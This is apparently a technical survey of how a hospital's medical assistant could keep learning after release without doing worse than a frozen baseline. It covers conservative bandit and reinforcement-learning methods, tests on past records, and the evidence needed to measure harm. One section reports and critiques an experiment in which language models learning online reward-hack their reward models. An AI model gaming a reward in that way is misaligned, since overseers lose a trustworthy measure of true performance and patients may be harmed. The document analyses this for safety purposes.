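P(A beats B) = σ(f(A) − f(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

People's choices between two answers depend only on the difference in utility. Suppose the baseline's answer has a utility of 1 and a new answer 0.8, so people prefer the new one 45% of the time. The new answer has 80% of the baseline's utility, which is too little if α = 0.1. If we add 10 to every utility, people make the same choices, but the new answer now has 98% of the baseline's utility and passes. Preferences alone therefore can't determine what fraction of the baseline's utility an answer has.

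In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee replace utility with a *score*, s, which is the probability that an answer would beat the best answer available for the same prompt. The best answer scores 0.5 and no answer scores more. In each round the system shows two answers, x and y, and the constraint is

Σ max(s(x), s(y)) ≥ (1 − α) · Σ s(b), summed over all rounds so far,

where b is the baseline's answer. If the baseline would beat the best answer 40% of the time, it scores 0.4, and α = 0.1 requires an average of at least 0.36.

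The score also changes how much each prompt counts. If much better answers than the baseline's are available for a prompt, the baseline might score only 0.1, and showing two worthless answers uses 0.09 of the budget. Showing them on a prompt where the baseline is already the best would use 0.45. So if the hospital's baseline serves dialysis patients badly, serving them even worse uses little of the budget.

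### Why CLUCB's test fails

CLUCB allows a trial only if the learner's total reward would satisfy the constraint under the least favourable plausible weights. Deb and colleagues prove that this test can fail badly when the learner receives comparisons, even if it knows the baseline's utilities exactly.

In their example, each answer has two features. The first always equals 1 and contributes 0.5 to the utility. The second varies from answer to answer and contributes between 0 and 0.225 when α = 0.1. When people compare two answers, the constant feature cancels out, so the learner can never tell from comparisons whether it contributes 0.5 or zero. In the worst plausible case, a trial is worth at most 0.225, while the constraint requires at least 0.45 per round. To make up the difference, the learner must use the baseline in at least 45% of rounds forever, and its regret grows in proportion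 to the number of rounds. Yet every trial would have been safe, because the baseline in this example always picks the worse of the two available answers.

The problem comes from the test rather than from comparisons themselves, because the constant feature also cancels out of the test if the learner measures each trial relative to the baseline's known utility. But a hospital is unlikely to know those utilities.

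### A test based on differences

MaxInP-BC, the first of two algorithms from Deb and colleagues, needs only differences. It adds a safety test to an algorithm from *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020), which shows the pair whose comparison would be most informative. MaxInP-BC assumes that utility is a weighted sum of d features. In each round, it does the following:

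1. It fits the weights to the comparisons so far and forms a confidence set around them.
2. It discards every answer that is certainly worse than another available answer.
3. It proposes the two remaining answers whose difference in utility is most uncertain. From this uncertainty it calculates c, a limit on how far any remaining answer can fall short of the best.
4. It adds ½ − c/4 − (1 − α) · s(b) to the budget. If the result is zero or more, it shows the pair.
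5. Otherwise it shows the baseline's answer next to the remaining answer whose difference from it is most uncertain. The budget then rises by α · s(b) instead.

The ½ in the fourth step is the best answer's score, which doesn't need to be estimated. The slope of σ is at most ¼, so an answer within c of the best scores at least ½ − c/4. With s(b) = 0.4 and α = 0.1, a pair with c = 0.2 adds 0.09 to the budget, while a pair with c = 2 subtracts 0.36, which takes nine fallback rounds to add back.

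Because the constraint counts only the better of the two answers, the baseline's answer can be shown alongside any other. Comparing it with itself would produce a random choice, from which the learner would learn nothing. Deb and colleagues prove that the fallback comparison is at least half as uncertain as the rejected one, so the learner keeps learning while it falls back.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds in every round. After T rounds, the regret is at most of order

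d√T/κ + Δd²/(κ²α²s²),

ignoring logarithms. Here Δ is the baseline's largest gap to the best answer, s its lowest score, and κ the smallest slope of σ over the possible differences in utility. The cost of conservatism, the second term, doesn't grow with T. But it can be enormous, because κ is tiny when some answers are much better than others. If the best possible answer would beat the worst 73% of the time, 1/κ² is about 26. If it would win 99.3% of the time, as a good medical answer should against a dangerous one, 1/κ² is about 22,600.

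The exact bound on the number of fallbacks is loose even in the mild case. It allows about 1.6 billion fallback rounds with ten features, α = 0.05, δ = 0.05, a baseline that always scores at least 0.4, and the algorithm's other constant set to 1.

### Utilities that are not linear

The other algorithm, BTIGW-BC, works with any class of utility functions that contains the true one, provided that an online learner can predict comparisons almost as well as the best function in the class. It draws two answers at random, giving lower probability to those with lower predicted utility. It has no confidence set for single answers, so it uses a theoretical upper bound on its total regret instead. Each trial adds ½ − (1 − α) · s(b) to a running credit, and each fallback adds α · s(b). The algorithm allows a trial only if the credit, including this trial's contribution, is at least a quarter of the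 regret bound for that round. Otherwise it falls back to showing the baseline's answer with one random partner.

The system can't simply rely on predicted scores. In an example from Deb and colleagues, the learner keeps showing two equally good answers and correctly predicts that each wins half the time. It estimates that both score 0.40, the same as the baseline, but they actually score 0.25. Comparing either answer with the baseline would reveal the error, because the answer would win only a third of the time.

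BTIGW-BC satisfies the constraint in every round with high probability, and its regret is of order

√(KTA) + ΔKA/(α²s²), with A = R/κ + 1/κ²,

ignoring logarithms. K is the number of available answers, and R limits how much worse the online learner predicts, in total, than the best function in the class.

### The experiments

Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on artificial data, with 50 runs of 10,000 rounds in each setting. The table gives the lowest ratio of the learner's total score to the baseline's, averaged over runs, and the regret relative to the same algorithm without a constraint.

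| Utilities | Required ratio | Unconstrained, lowest ratio | Conservative, lowest ratio | Conservative, regret | Baseline only, regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.839 | 0.991 | 1.39 | about 4.9 |
| General | 0.98 | 0.862 | 1.014 | 2.69 | about 6.6 |

The unconstrained learners broke the constraint only early on, for about 100 rounds with linear utilities and 190 with general ones. With general utilities and a looser constraint (α of 0.05 or more), the conservative algorithm did at least as well as the unconstrained one.

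These results don't test the theorems directly. The researchers tuned the width of the confidence sets, and the width they chose for MaxInP-BC was a twentieth of what the proof requires. They also measured violations on the average of the 50 runs, so individual runs may have broken the constraint. The experiments do show that far less caution than the theory requires can be enough when the utilities follow the assumed model.

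### Who sees the worse answer

The constraint does not limit how bad the worse answer in a pair can be. That may be acceptable for search results, where a user can ignore a poor suggestion, but a patient who sees two answers about a medicine may follow the wrong one.

Suppose the hospital's system falls back and shows the baseline's answer, which scores 0.4, next to a new answer that loses to it 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the new answer scores about 0.14. Under the theorem, this round counts as safe, with a score of 0.4. But if patients follow the answer they prefer, one in five follows the new one, and the average score is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.14, or about 0.35, which is below the required 0.36.

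Regret here counts both answers in each comparison. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) contrasts this with the less strict "weak regret", which counts only the better answer. Low regret means that bad answers become rare over time, but it doesn't protect the first patients from them.

Deb and colleagues leave open a version in which every pair must meet the standard, as every action must in the work of Khezeli and Bitar and of Moradipari and colleagues. Even that version would guarantee only the better answer in each pair.

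An older design measures safety separately from usefulness. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) start from a few options known to be safe and take numerical safety measurements, such as how comfortable a patient finds a treatment. They extend the safe set step by step by assuming that similar options are similarly safe. They then look for the most useful option in that set, for which comparisons between options are enough. Every option they try has to be safe with high probability. They used the method to choose settings for spinal cord stimulation, where a small change in the setting should have a small effect. The similarity assumption can fail for written answers, because removing the word "not" can make a safe answer dangerous.

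### A loop for the hospital's assistant

The hospital could run MaxInP-BC on its assistant as follows. Each step depends on at least one doubtful assumption.

1. A patient asks a question. The system draws several answers from the adapted model and one from the baseline, and turns each into features. The proof assumes that one fixed set of weights on these features gives the utility for every patient.
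2. The system proposes two adapted answers and calculates c. The value is valid only if all earlier comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry–Luce model.
3. It runs the safety test, which uses the baseline's score on this question. Nobody knows that score, but Deb and colleagues prove that bounds are enough. The system can assume 0.5 when it considers a trial and the lowest possible score when it credits a fallback. The hospital then has to know how far the baseline can ever fall short of the best available answer.
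4. It shows the two adapted answers if they pass, and otherwise the baseline's answer with an adapted one. Most assistants show a single answer, which produces no comparison.
5. The patient chooses, and the system updates its weights before the next question. The proof assumes that every patient replies at once.

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop without a baseline constraint. An unchanged language model writes two answers token by token. A small reward model learns the user's taste and steers both answers, one of which is also steered toward text whose reward is uncertain. GPT-4o played the user, with a preference such as concise answers. The reward score rose sharply over the first 20 comparisons and peaked after 40 to 60.

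In one of their tests, most of the measured gain probably didn't come from the comparisons. Flipping about 30% of the labels lowered the score only from 0.656 to 0.649. Flipping half of them at random removes all information about the user's preference, yet the score was still 0.610, compared with 0.451 for an untrained reward model. Steering too strongly also lowered the score, which was highest when the weight on the reward was 1 and lower at 2 and 5.

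### Late, missing and false replies

Many patients will never say which answer they preferred, and others will reply hours later. *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (2024) studies a learner that records a zero until a reply arrives, so a missing reply looks like a loss for one of the two answers. If an answer wins 60% of comparisons but only half the patients reply, it appears to win 30%.

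Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) correct for missing replies in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* by dividing each recorded win by ρ, the known probability that a reply arrives within M rounds. Their regret bound grows in proportion to M/ρ, so with M = 50 and ρ = 0.5 it is about 100 times as high as with immediate replies. The correction assumes that the chance of a reply doesn't depend on which answer the patient preferred. If 80% of patients who prefer the new answer reply but only 40% of the others do, an answer that really wins 60% of the time wins 75% of the recorded comparisons.

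MaxInP-BC also reduces its uncertainty as soon as it shows a pair, before a patient has judged it. The hospital would have to count only the pairs that patients have judged. Otherwise, missing replies would count as evidence in the safety test.

Dishonest replies are harder to correct. Di and colleagues study an attacker who sees both answers and the true preference and can flip up to C labels. Their algorithm gives less weight to highly uncertain comparisons, and its regret is of order d√T/κ + dC/κ, which they prove is close to the best possible. Ignoring constants, 100 flipped labels in 10,000 double the regret bound. MaxInP-BC has no such defence, so false labels can push the true weights out of its confidence set, in which case the safety guarantee no longer holds.

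Careless replies cause a similar problem. Suppose patients prefer a good answer to a dangerous one 99% of the time, but click the wrong button 10% of the time. They then choose the good answer 89% of the time. The estimated difference in utility is 2.1 instead of 4.6, so the model underestimates how bad the dangerous answer is.

Preferences may not fit the model either. Three groups of patients can produce a cycle in which answer A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No answer is best in that case, and the score has no meaning. Deb and colleagues leave this case open. Tastes can also change, and Qu and colleagues leave long-term changes to future work. Preferences are also a poor measure of harm, even when they are honest and stable.

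### Which rewards can be learned at all

A learner can't generalise from old prompts to new ones if any pattern of preferences is possible. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) determine exactly when learning is possible in a simple case where each answer is either acceptable or not. The learner sees prompts, each with several answers from a base model and labels marking the acceptable ones. It must then pick an acceptable answer to a new prompt from a fresh sample of the base model's answers. For every prompt, the base model must give an acceptable answer with probability at least γ, and the true reward must belong to a known class.

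Whether this is possible depends on the *alignment dimension* of the class of reward functions. This is defined using lists of prompts that each have two answers, one acceptable and one unacceptable. If, for every way of choosing the acceptable answers on a list, some reward function in the class fits that choice, then labels for some prompts give no information about the others. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest such list. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable if and only if this number is finite. If an answer is acceptable whenever a weighted sum of d features passes a threshold, the dimension is at most d.

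Choosing a good answer can be much easier than learning which answers are good. Suppose "ask your pharmacist" is acceptable for every question, while naming a dose is acceptable for some questions, with no pattern. A learner can't work out which questions those are from any finite set of labels. A reward model that fits all the labels may accept both answers to a new question, and best-of-N may then return the wrong one. But a learner that chooses "ask your pharmacist" whenever it is in the sample needs no labels, and the alignment dimension here is zero.

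For any class with a finite dimension, Hanneke and colleagues train a model to tell which of two answers is acceptable when only one is. They then use it to compare every pair of answers in the sample and serve the one with the most wins. If all these comparisons are right and the sample contains B unacceptable answers, each acceptable answer wins at least B times and each unacceptable one at most B − 1 times.

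The number of labels needed rises quickly as the hospital raises the share of answers that must be acceptable. If the base model's answers are acceptable 80% of the time and the hospital wants 99.9%, ten answers per prompt are enough, but the bound on the number of labelled prompts is on the order of 100,000 for each unit of dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem doesn't cover the quality of answers served while the hospital is still collecting labels.

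These labels contain more information than preferences. Anyone who knows which answers are acceptable can simulate comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, so a class that is unlearnable from labels is also unlearnable from such comparisons. A class that is learnable from labels may still be unlearnable from comparisons. Hanneke and colleagues leave open which classes a system can learn when answers vary in quality by degrees and people say only which of two they prefer.

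## What changes when the model's weights are updated during use?

When a hospital updates its model's weights during use, it changes the policy for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the update. A bandit algorithm such as Conservative UCB chooses from a fixed list of options and gradually collects evidence about each one. Each weight update adds a new option with no trials, and what clinicians learned about Monday's version may not hold for Tuesday's. With nightly updates, Conservative UCB might learn little about one version before the next arrives.

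Updates can also reinforce one another. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) found in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that training a model on the prompts it receives in use, without outside labels, can amplify its existing safe or harmful tendencies.

Tasks with several steps cause a separate problem, even if the weights never change. A bandit guarantee assumes that the model's answer doesn't affect the questions it gets later. But a patient who gets bad advice, for example, may come back sicker or stop coming back.

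### A constraint for tasks with several steps

Reinforcement learning usually models such a task as a Markov decision process. In each state the system takes an action, which earns a reward and affects how likely each possible next state is. For an assistant that sends a patient one message a day, the state would include the patient's condition and the messages so far.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, consider four ways to require that a learner stay close to its baseline in this setting:

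- The learner could compare the long-run average reward of each policy it serves with the baseline's. But a policy may not run long enough to reach its average, so the learner could meet this constraint and still do badly.
- It could compare the rewards actually received. Even the best policy would sometimes fail this test through bad luck, and an allowance for luck would have to grow like √t.
- It could compare expected rewards, averaged over everything the learner might have done. The learner only sees one run of itself, so it can't estimate this average well.
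- It could take the sequence of policies it has served as given, and compare their expected total reward with what the baseline would have earned from the start. The learner can estimate this from its data.

Garcelon and colleagues choose the last of these and require it to hold at all times with high probability. If the task consists of episodes of fixed length that all start from the same state, the constraint looks like the one for bandits:

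V(π₁) + V(π₂) + … + V(πₖ) ≥ (1 − α) · k · V(π₀), for every k,

where V is a policy's expected total reward over one episode, πⱼ is the policy served in episode j and π₀ is the baseline.

### Why the baseline may not rebuild the budget

In the bandit problem, every baseline round adds αμ₀ to the budget. But in a task with several steps, the baseline may have to start from a state it would never have reached by itself.

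Suppose the baseline's daily messages earn 0.8 on average while the patient takes the medicine, and an experimental message leads the patient to stop. The baseline then earns only 0.3 a day and has a 10% chance each day of persuading the patient to start again. With α = 0.1, the constraint requires 0.72 a day, so the budget falls by 0.42 a day for ten days on average, or 4.2 in total. Once the patient restarts, the hospital needs about 53 normal days to restore the budget. In a bandit problem with the same numbers, the worst trial lowers the budget by 0.72, which nine baseline rounds restore. If the patient never restarts, the budget falls every day even though the hospital is using the baseline.

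### Testing a policy before it runs

The algorithm from Garcelon and colleagues, CUCRL2, has to decide whether a policy is safe before running it, and it can't switch policies at every step. It works in episodes whose length depends on the data. At the start of each one, it does the following:

1. It estimates the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states, and forms a set of plausible models of the environment.
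2. It finds the policy with the highest long-run average under the most favourable model.
3. It calculates that policy's long-run average under the least favourable model.
4. It adds up the lowest plausible reward from all past episodes and the proposed one. For each episode, this is the length times the pessimistic average, minus an allowance for starting in a bad state.
5. If the total is at least (1 − α) times the most that the baseline could have earned, it runs the new policy for the whole episode. Otherwise it runs the baseline.

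(The published formula for the test leaves out the factor 1 − α for past episodes, but the proof includes it. Without it, playing the baseline would never add to the budget.)

The length of the next episode isn't known in advance, so the algorithm limits each episode to one step more than the previous one. When the policy appears to perform worse than the constraint requires, the algorithm assumes the episode will run to that limit.

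Switching policies uses up budget because of the allowance for bad starting states. Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a warehouse problem in which the baseline averaged a reward of 0.565 per step, the best policy averaged 0.603, and the baseline's allowance was 0.651. With α = 0.1, each baseline step adds 0.0565, so an episode has to last about 12 steps to offset the allowance and add anything to the test's calculated budget.

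This is one reason why the bound on the number of baseline steps grows like √T over T steps, whereas for bandits it hardly grows. The total regret is still of order √T, as it is without the constraint. In 100 runs of the warehouse simulation, each 70,000 steps long, CUCRL2 satisfied the constraint at every α tested. Without the test, the same learner often violated the constraint during the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

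The proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state from every other state. The bound on baseline steps includes the longest expected time that any policy takes to get from one state to another. If some policy can lead to a state that no policy can leave, this time is infinite and the bound is useless. The proof therefore doesn't cover settings where harm can be irreversible, which is the kind of harm a hospital most needs to avoid. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a learner can work without this assumption.

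Episodes that restart from the same state avoid the problem, because a loss in one can't carry over into the next. The number of baseline episodes then grows only with the logarithm of T. But the bound is also proportional to H⁵S²A, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With ten steps, 100 states and ten actions, this factor is ten billion. A language model has far more than 100 states, because every distinct conversation is a separate state.

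A restart also doesn't help the patient whose episode went badly. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) uses a stricter constraint that requires the expected reward of every episode to stay close to the baseline's. Like the stage-wise rule for bandits, this constraint prevents good episodes from making up for bad ones.

### Checking an update against old records

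A hospital could instead run each new policy only after a test on existing records. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, gave an early method for this. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as the baseline's, and an accepted probability of failure δ. The method then does the following:

1. It puts a fifth of the records aside for choosing a candidate and keeps the rest for the test.
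2. It searches for the policy that it expects to perform best among those likely to pass.
3. It uses the test records to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is at or above the minimum, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in use.

Testing on separate records avoids the optimizer's curse. The lower bound uses importance weights, as Conformal Policy Control does, but here each weight covers a whole sequence of actions. Thomas and colleagues tried a bound that is always valid and two approximate ones that need less data. On a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the method approved an improvement after 900 recorded attempts with the valid bound, or 400 when the search also limited how far the candidate could move from the initial policy.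 With repeated updates and the better approximate bound, it found improvements after as few as 50 attempts. Unsafe approvals were below 0.6% on this task, although δ allowed 5%, and there were none on a grid puzzle or a simulation of online advertising.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents a related method that avoids an all-or-nothing choice between the new policy and the baseline. The new policy can differ from the baseline only where there are enough records, and it copies the baseline elsewhere.

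### When updates keep coming

Thomas and colleagues also describe a version that repeats the test. It serves the best policy approved so far, collects new records and tests another candidate. The 2015 paper bounded the chance of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds at 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates, so a hospital that updates nightly would have no overall guarantee after three weeks.

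The hospital can fix this by allowing each update a smaller chance of error. If the allowance for the kth update is proportional to 1/k² and all the allowances add up to 0.05, the 50th update gets about 0.000012. With a simple Hoeffding bound, that update needs nearly four times as many test records as it would at 0.05 to get the same margin. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) also spreads one error allowance over all updates, but it reuses the same test set. This reuse is valid because the process that proposes updates receives only the pass or fail result for each one.

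The choice of which version to compare each update with also matters. If the hospital compares each version only with the one before, small losses add up, as in the simulations of medical devices by Feng, Emerson and Simon. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) prove a limit on the total loss for systems that must do well on several categories of task. If every update has to stay within a tolerance η of the original version's estimated score in each category, no category ever falls more than η + 2ε below its true starting level, where ε is the largest error in the estimates. This limit does not grow with the number of accepted updates.

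Hamm and Zhang tested their rule on a language model while another process kept editing its prompt. When the rule checked only the average score, at least one category fell substantially at some point in 13 of 30 runs. The average still rose, and the drop was never visible in the final version, so a check at the end would have missed it. When the rule compared each category with the original version or with the best level so far, no category fell substantially in any of the 30 runs.

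The theorem holds whatever the update changes, including weights, but it needs a lot of data. Suppose a hospital tests ten groups of questions on 1,000 fresh items each, makes 50 updates and accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. Hamm and Zhang's formula then gives an ε of about 0.075. With η = 0.02, the guarantee allows a group's score to fall by up to 17 percentage points. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 56,000 items per group for every update.

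Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, use a less demanding standard. They limit the expected share of accepted updates that are worse, by more than a set tolerance, than the version they replace. In tests with two language models on three sets of tasks, 45.59% of the updates accepted by a rule that took any higher-scoring update were inferior. Their method reduced this to 2.78% and still improved the system. Here too the updates changed the prompts and tools around the model, not its weights. Their standard allows the number of bad updates to grow with the number accepted, and it compares each update with the current version, so it doesn't limit how far the system can fall below the original.

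### Learning without a model of the environment

CUCRL2 has to estimate how likely every state is to follow every other, which isn't possible for conversations. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, do without these estimates. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do from records of others. Their algorithm, COPTIMIST, does the following in each episode:

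1. It estimates the value of every policy it could serve by reweighting all the episodes recorded so far. An episode's weight is its probability under that policy divided by its average probability under the policies already served. The algorithm cuts off very large weights.
2. It proposes the policy with the highest estimate plus a margin for uncertainty.
3. It takes the estimates for all the policies served so far and the proposed one, subtracts the margin from each and adds them up.
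4. If the total is at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total, it runs the proposed policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline. Either way, it stores the episode.

The algorithm can compute the importance weights without a model of the patient. Given the same conversation so far, a patient is equally likely to send a particular reply whichever policy wrote the answers, so the reply probabilities cancel out, leaving only the probabilities of the algorithm's own answers.

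Daoudi and colleagues prove that the constraint holds in every episode with high probability, and that the number of baseline episodes grows only as a power of the logarithm of the total number of episodes. The proof assumes that the policies overlap enough to keep the weights from growing too large. This is hard in long episodes, because an episode's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose the squared weight of one step averages 1.2, and the steps are independent. Over ten steps, the average squared weight is 6.2, so 10,000 recorded conversations provide about as much information as 1,600 conversations with the new policy. Over 50 steps, the average is about 9,100, and the same 10,000 conversations provide about as much information as one.

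In a small grid world with α = 0.1, COPTIMIST never broke the constraint, but an algorithm that estimated a model of the environment had lower regret. On a continuous version of the car task, COPTIMIST again never broke the constraint and did almost as well as the unconstrained learner, which did break it at first. But that test used α = 0.5, so the learner only had to earn half the baseline's reward. The researchers also capped the uncertainty margins at 20, and the baseline was worth 17. With other caps, learning could take more than 5,000 episodes.

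For neural networks, Daoudi and colleagues replace the weights with a learned predictor of a policy's future reward. They measure its uncertainty by training it several times on different parts of the data and checking how much the results disagree. On a pole-balancing task, the conservative learner stayed close to the baseline early on, while the ordinary one fell far below it. On two simulated walking robots with α = 0.2, the conservative learner was safe most of the time and also learned faster, probably because the baseline supplied good data. But the predictors tended to overestimate rewards, so the researchers had to make the test stricter than the constraint. Each experiment had only three runs, and there is no proof that the constraint holds for the neural-network version.

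### What a language model would need

To use such a test on its assistant, the hospital would need a frozen copy of the baseline. The copy has to include the instructions, filters and reference documents that the model uses, since changing any of them changes the policy. It also has to stay available as long as the system adapts. If the hospital rents its model from a company, it depends on that company to keep the old version running.

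The hospital would also have to record each answer's probability under the model version that gave it. An update overwrites the model weights that produced the answer, so the hospital would need a copy of the old version to calculate the probability later. COPTIMIST also needs the probability of each recorded conversation under every version served so far, because it uses these probabilities to calculate its importance weights.

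For single answers, the hospital could avoid importance weights by having the updated model answer stored prompts and clinicians mark the answers before any patient sees one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the approach of Thomas and colleagues to language models, using an upper bound on unsafe behaviour as the test. Stored prompts are less useful for whole conversations, because the recorded patients were replying to the old model's answers.

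Every update would have to pass the test before it goes live. Suppose the baseline gives one harmful answer in 1,000, and the hospital wants 95% confidence that the updated model gives fewer than two per 1,000. It then needs about 1,500 marked answers with no harmful ones. An update exactly as safe as the baseline would fail this test 78% of the time, so the hospital would need a much larger sample to approve good updates reliably. A model that changes after every question can't go through such a test each time, so the hospital would have to collect the changes and release them in batches.

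Updating the model's weights can change the prompts that patients send, so the method in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) widens its safety margins to allow for this.

Finally, the baseline has to be able to recover. Restoring the old weights removes the update but doesn't undo what it did to patients. If the new version has persuaded someone to stop a treatment, the baseline has to take over a conversation it would never have had, while its good record comes only from conversations it led from the start. The hospital should therefore test the baseline on conversations that other versions began. For harm that no later answer can repair, the hospital needs a limit on each action instead of a budget.

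### Does a cautious start make later learning safer?

Training a model cautiously before release may not be a safe way to avoid some of this testing. In an experiment reported in *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), models that stayed closer to a reference model during offline training later showed more reward hacking when they learned online.

The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-14B, an open language model, with direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a coefficient that controls how strongly it keeps the model close to a reference model; the three copies used 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. Each copy then learned online from school maths questions, with the average score of three small reward models as its reward. The researchers measured true performance by the share of correct final answers.

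At each step they divided the reward score by its starting value, did the same for accuracy, and subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. When this "Goodhart gap" was positive, they counted it as damage from reward hacking. The total damage was 31.1 for the least cautious copy, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most cautious.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that cautious training narrows a model's answers to a range on which the reward models disagree, and that online training then quickly exploits the reward models' errors. Disagreement did rise with caution, from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09, but the rest of the explanation has little support. The entropy of the answers, a measure of their variety, was almost the same for all three copies, at 0.81 to 0.82. The most cautious copy's answers were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, although the original idea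 was that they would be further away. The proof in the appendix shows that entropy should rise with caution, the opposite of what it is meant to prove.

The main result is weak too. It comes from one model family and three settings, with no error bars. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation, but three numbers would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The same coefficient also set the strength of a penalty during online learning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of offline training.

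The measure of damage also has problems. The gap is positive whenever the score grew proportionally more than accuracy, even if accuracy did not fall. For most of the run the gap was negative, which by this definition is the reverse of reward hacking. For the least cautious copy, it fell as low as minus three million, which is plausible only if one of the starting values was close to zero. If that value was accuracy, almost any later correct answer would produce a huge negative gap, which counts as no damage, and the least cautious copy would look safer than it was.

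So the experiment doesn't establish that caution makes later learning more dangerous. But caution doesn't guarantee that later learning is safer either, because a limit on the released model doesn't constrain its updates. If each of five updates stays within a ratio cap of 2 relative to the version before it, harm can still grow 32-fold. A cap of 2 relative to the frozen baseline keeps harm to at most twice the baseline's, however many updates follow.

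## What must be true of the measure of harm?

A guarantee about harm covers only what the hospital records as harm. The table compares what three approaches need from that record: a conservative learner such as Conservative UCB, clipping a new policy using labelled records (as Prinster and colleagues do), and a ratio cap alone.

| Condition | Conservative learner | Clipping with records | Ratio cap alone |
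|---|---|---|---|
| Someone observes the harm | After every trial, and soon | In the baseline's records | Not needed |
| Harm has a known maximum | Yes | Yes | No, but it can't be negative |
| The baseline's harm is known | Yes, or estimated | It must be within the limit | Only to turn the ratio into a rate |
| Labels are unbiased | Yes | Yes | Only for the baseline's rate |
| The mix of prompts is stable | Unless the features capture the change | Yes | Only for the baseline's rate |

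### Harm has to come to light in time

A conservative learner updates its budget after each answer. Suppose the hospital's system answers 100 questions a day, and a wrong dose shows up in a blood test 30 days later. The system will have given 3,000 answers before the first result arrives. It can keep its guarantee by counting every unresolved trial as worth 0. With a baseline worth 0.5 and α = 0.1, that lets it try new answers on at most 300 of those 3,000 questions. If it instead counts the absence of a complaint as success, its budget will grow even as harm accumulates.

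Delay is less of a problem for clipping because the baseline's records can be months old. The hospital only has to wait before it starts. But if it updates the model every night, it will have gone through 30 versions before anyone knows how well the first one did.

Some harm is never recorded, for instance because the patient goes to another hospital. If the hospital records a quarter of all harm, whichever policy caused it, a policy that doubles true harm also doubles recorded harm, so recorded harm can still be used to compare policies. But it can't be used directly to enforce an absolute limit, since a limit of 1% on recorded harm allows a true rate of 4%.

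### The worst case needs a number

Conformal methods add an imaginary record with the greatest possible harm, B, so the number of real records needed grows with B. With τ = 0.05, the hospital needs at least 19 harmless records if B = 1, but at least 19,999 if clinicians score a rash as 1 and a death as 1,000.

The hospital could cap every harm score at 1, but then a policy that causes one more death and one fewer rash looks no worse. Separate limits for mild and severe harm avoid this, but the limit on deaths must be far lower, which requires far more records. A ratio cap doesn't have this problem, because it limits the increase in deaths and in rashes to the same factor, whatever score a death gets.

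AISI asks whether theory can bound the largest harm that a system's mistakes could cause under attack, given assumptions about the attacker's power. Its examples range from a typo in a discharge note to a recommendation of a hundredfold overdose. Until such a bound exists, whoever designs the scale sets B by judgement.

### How much a clean record proves

A promise that harm will at most double means little until someone has measured the baseline's harm. Clipping also requires this measurement, to show that the baseline is within the limit.

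Suppose clinicians check n independent answers and find no harm. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, then, 1,000 clean answers show only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

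If the sample contains one harmful answer, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the hospital needs about 47,000 answers. A good baseline will often fail the stricter test, which allows no harmful answers. If its true rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the maximum allowed, a sample of 30,000 still contains at least one harmful answer 63% of the time.

Depending on how the model adapts, the baseline may need to be much safer than the hospital's limit. Best-of-64 can make a harmful answer up to 64 times as likely, so guaranteeing at most 1 harmful answer in 10,000 requires a baseline that gives fewer than 1 in 640,000. Showing that the baseline is this safe takes about 1.9 million answers, none of them harmful.

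The 3/n rule also assumes that the cases are independent and the labels are correct. If 30,000 answers went to 3,000 patients, and a mistake about one patient's kidneys spoils all ten of that patient's answers, the effective sample size is closer to 3,000. If the labels detect only 40% of harm, the limit rises to 7.5/n.

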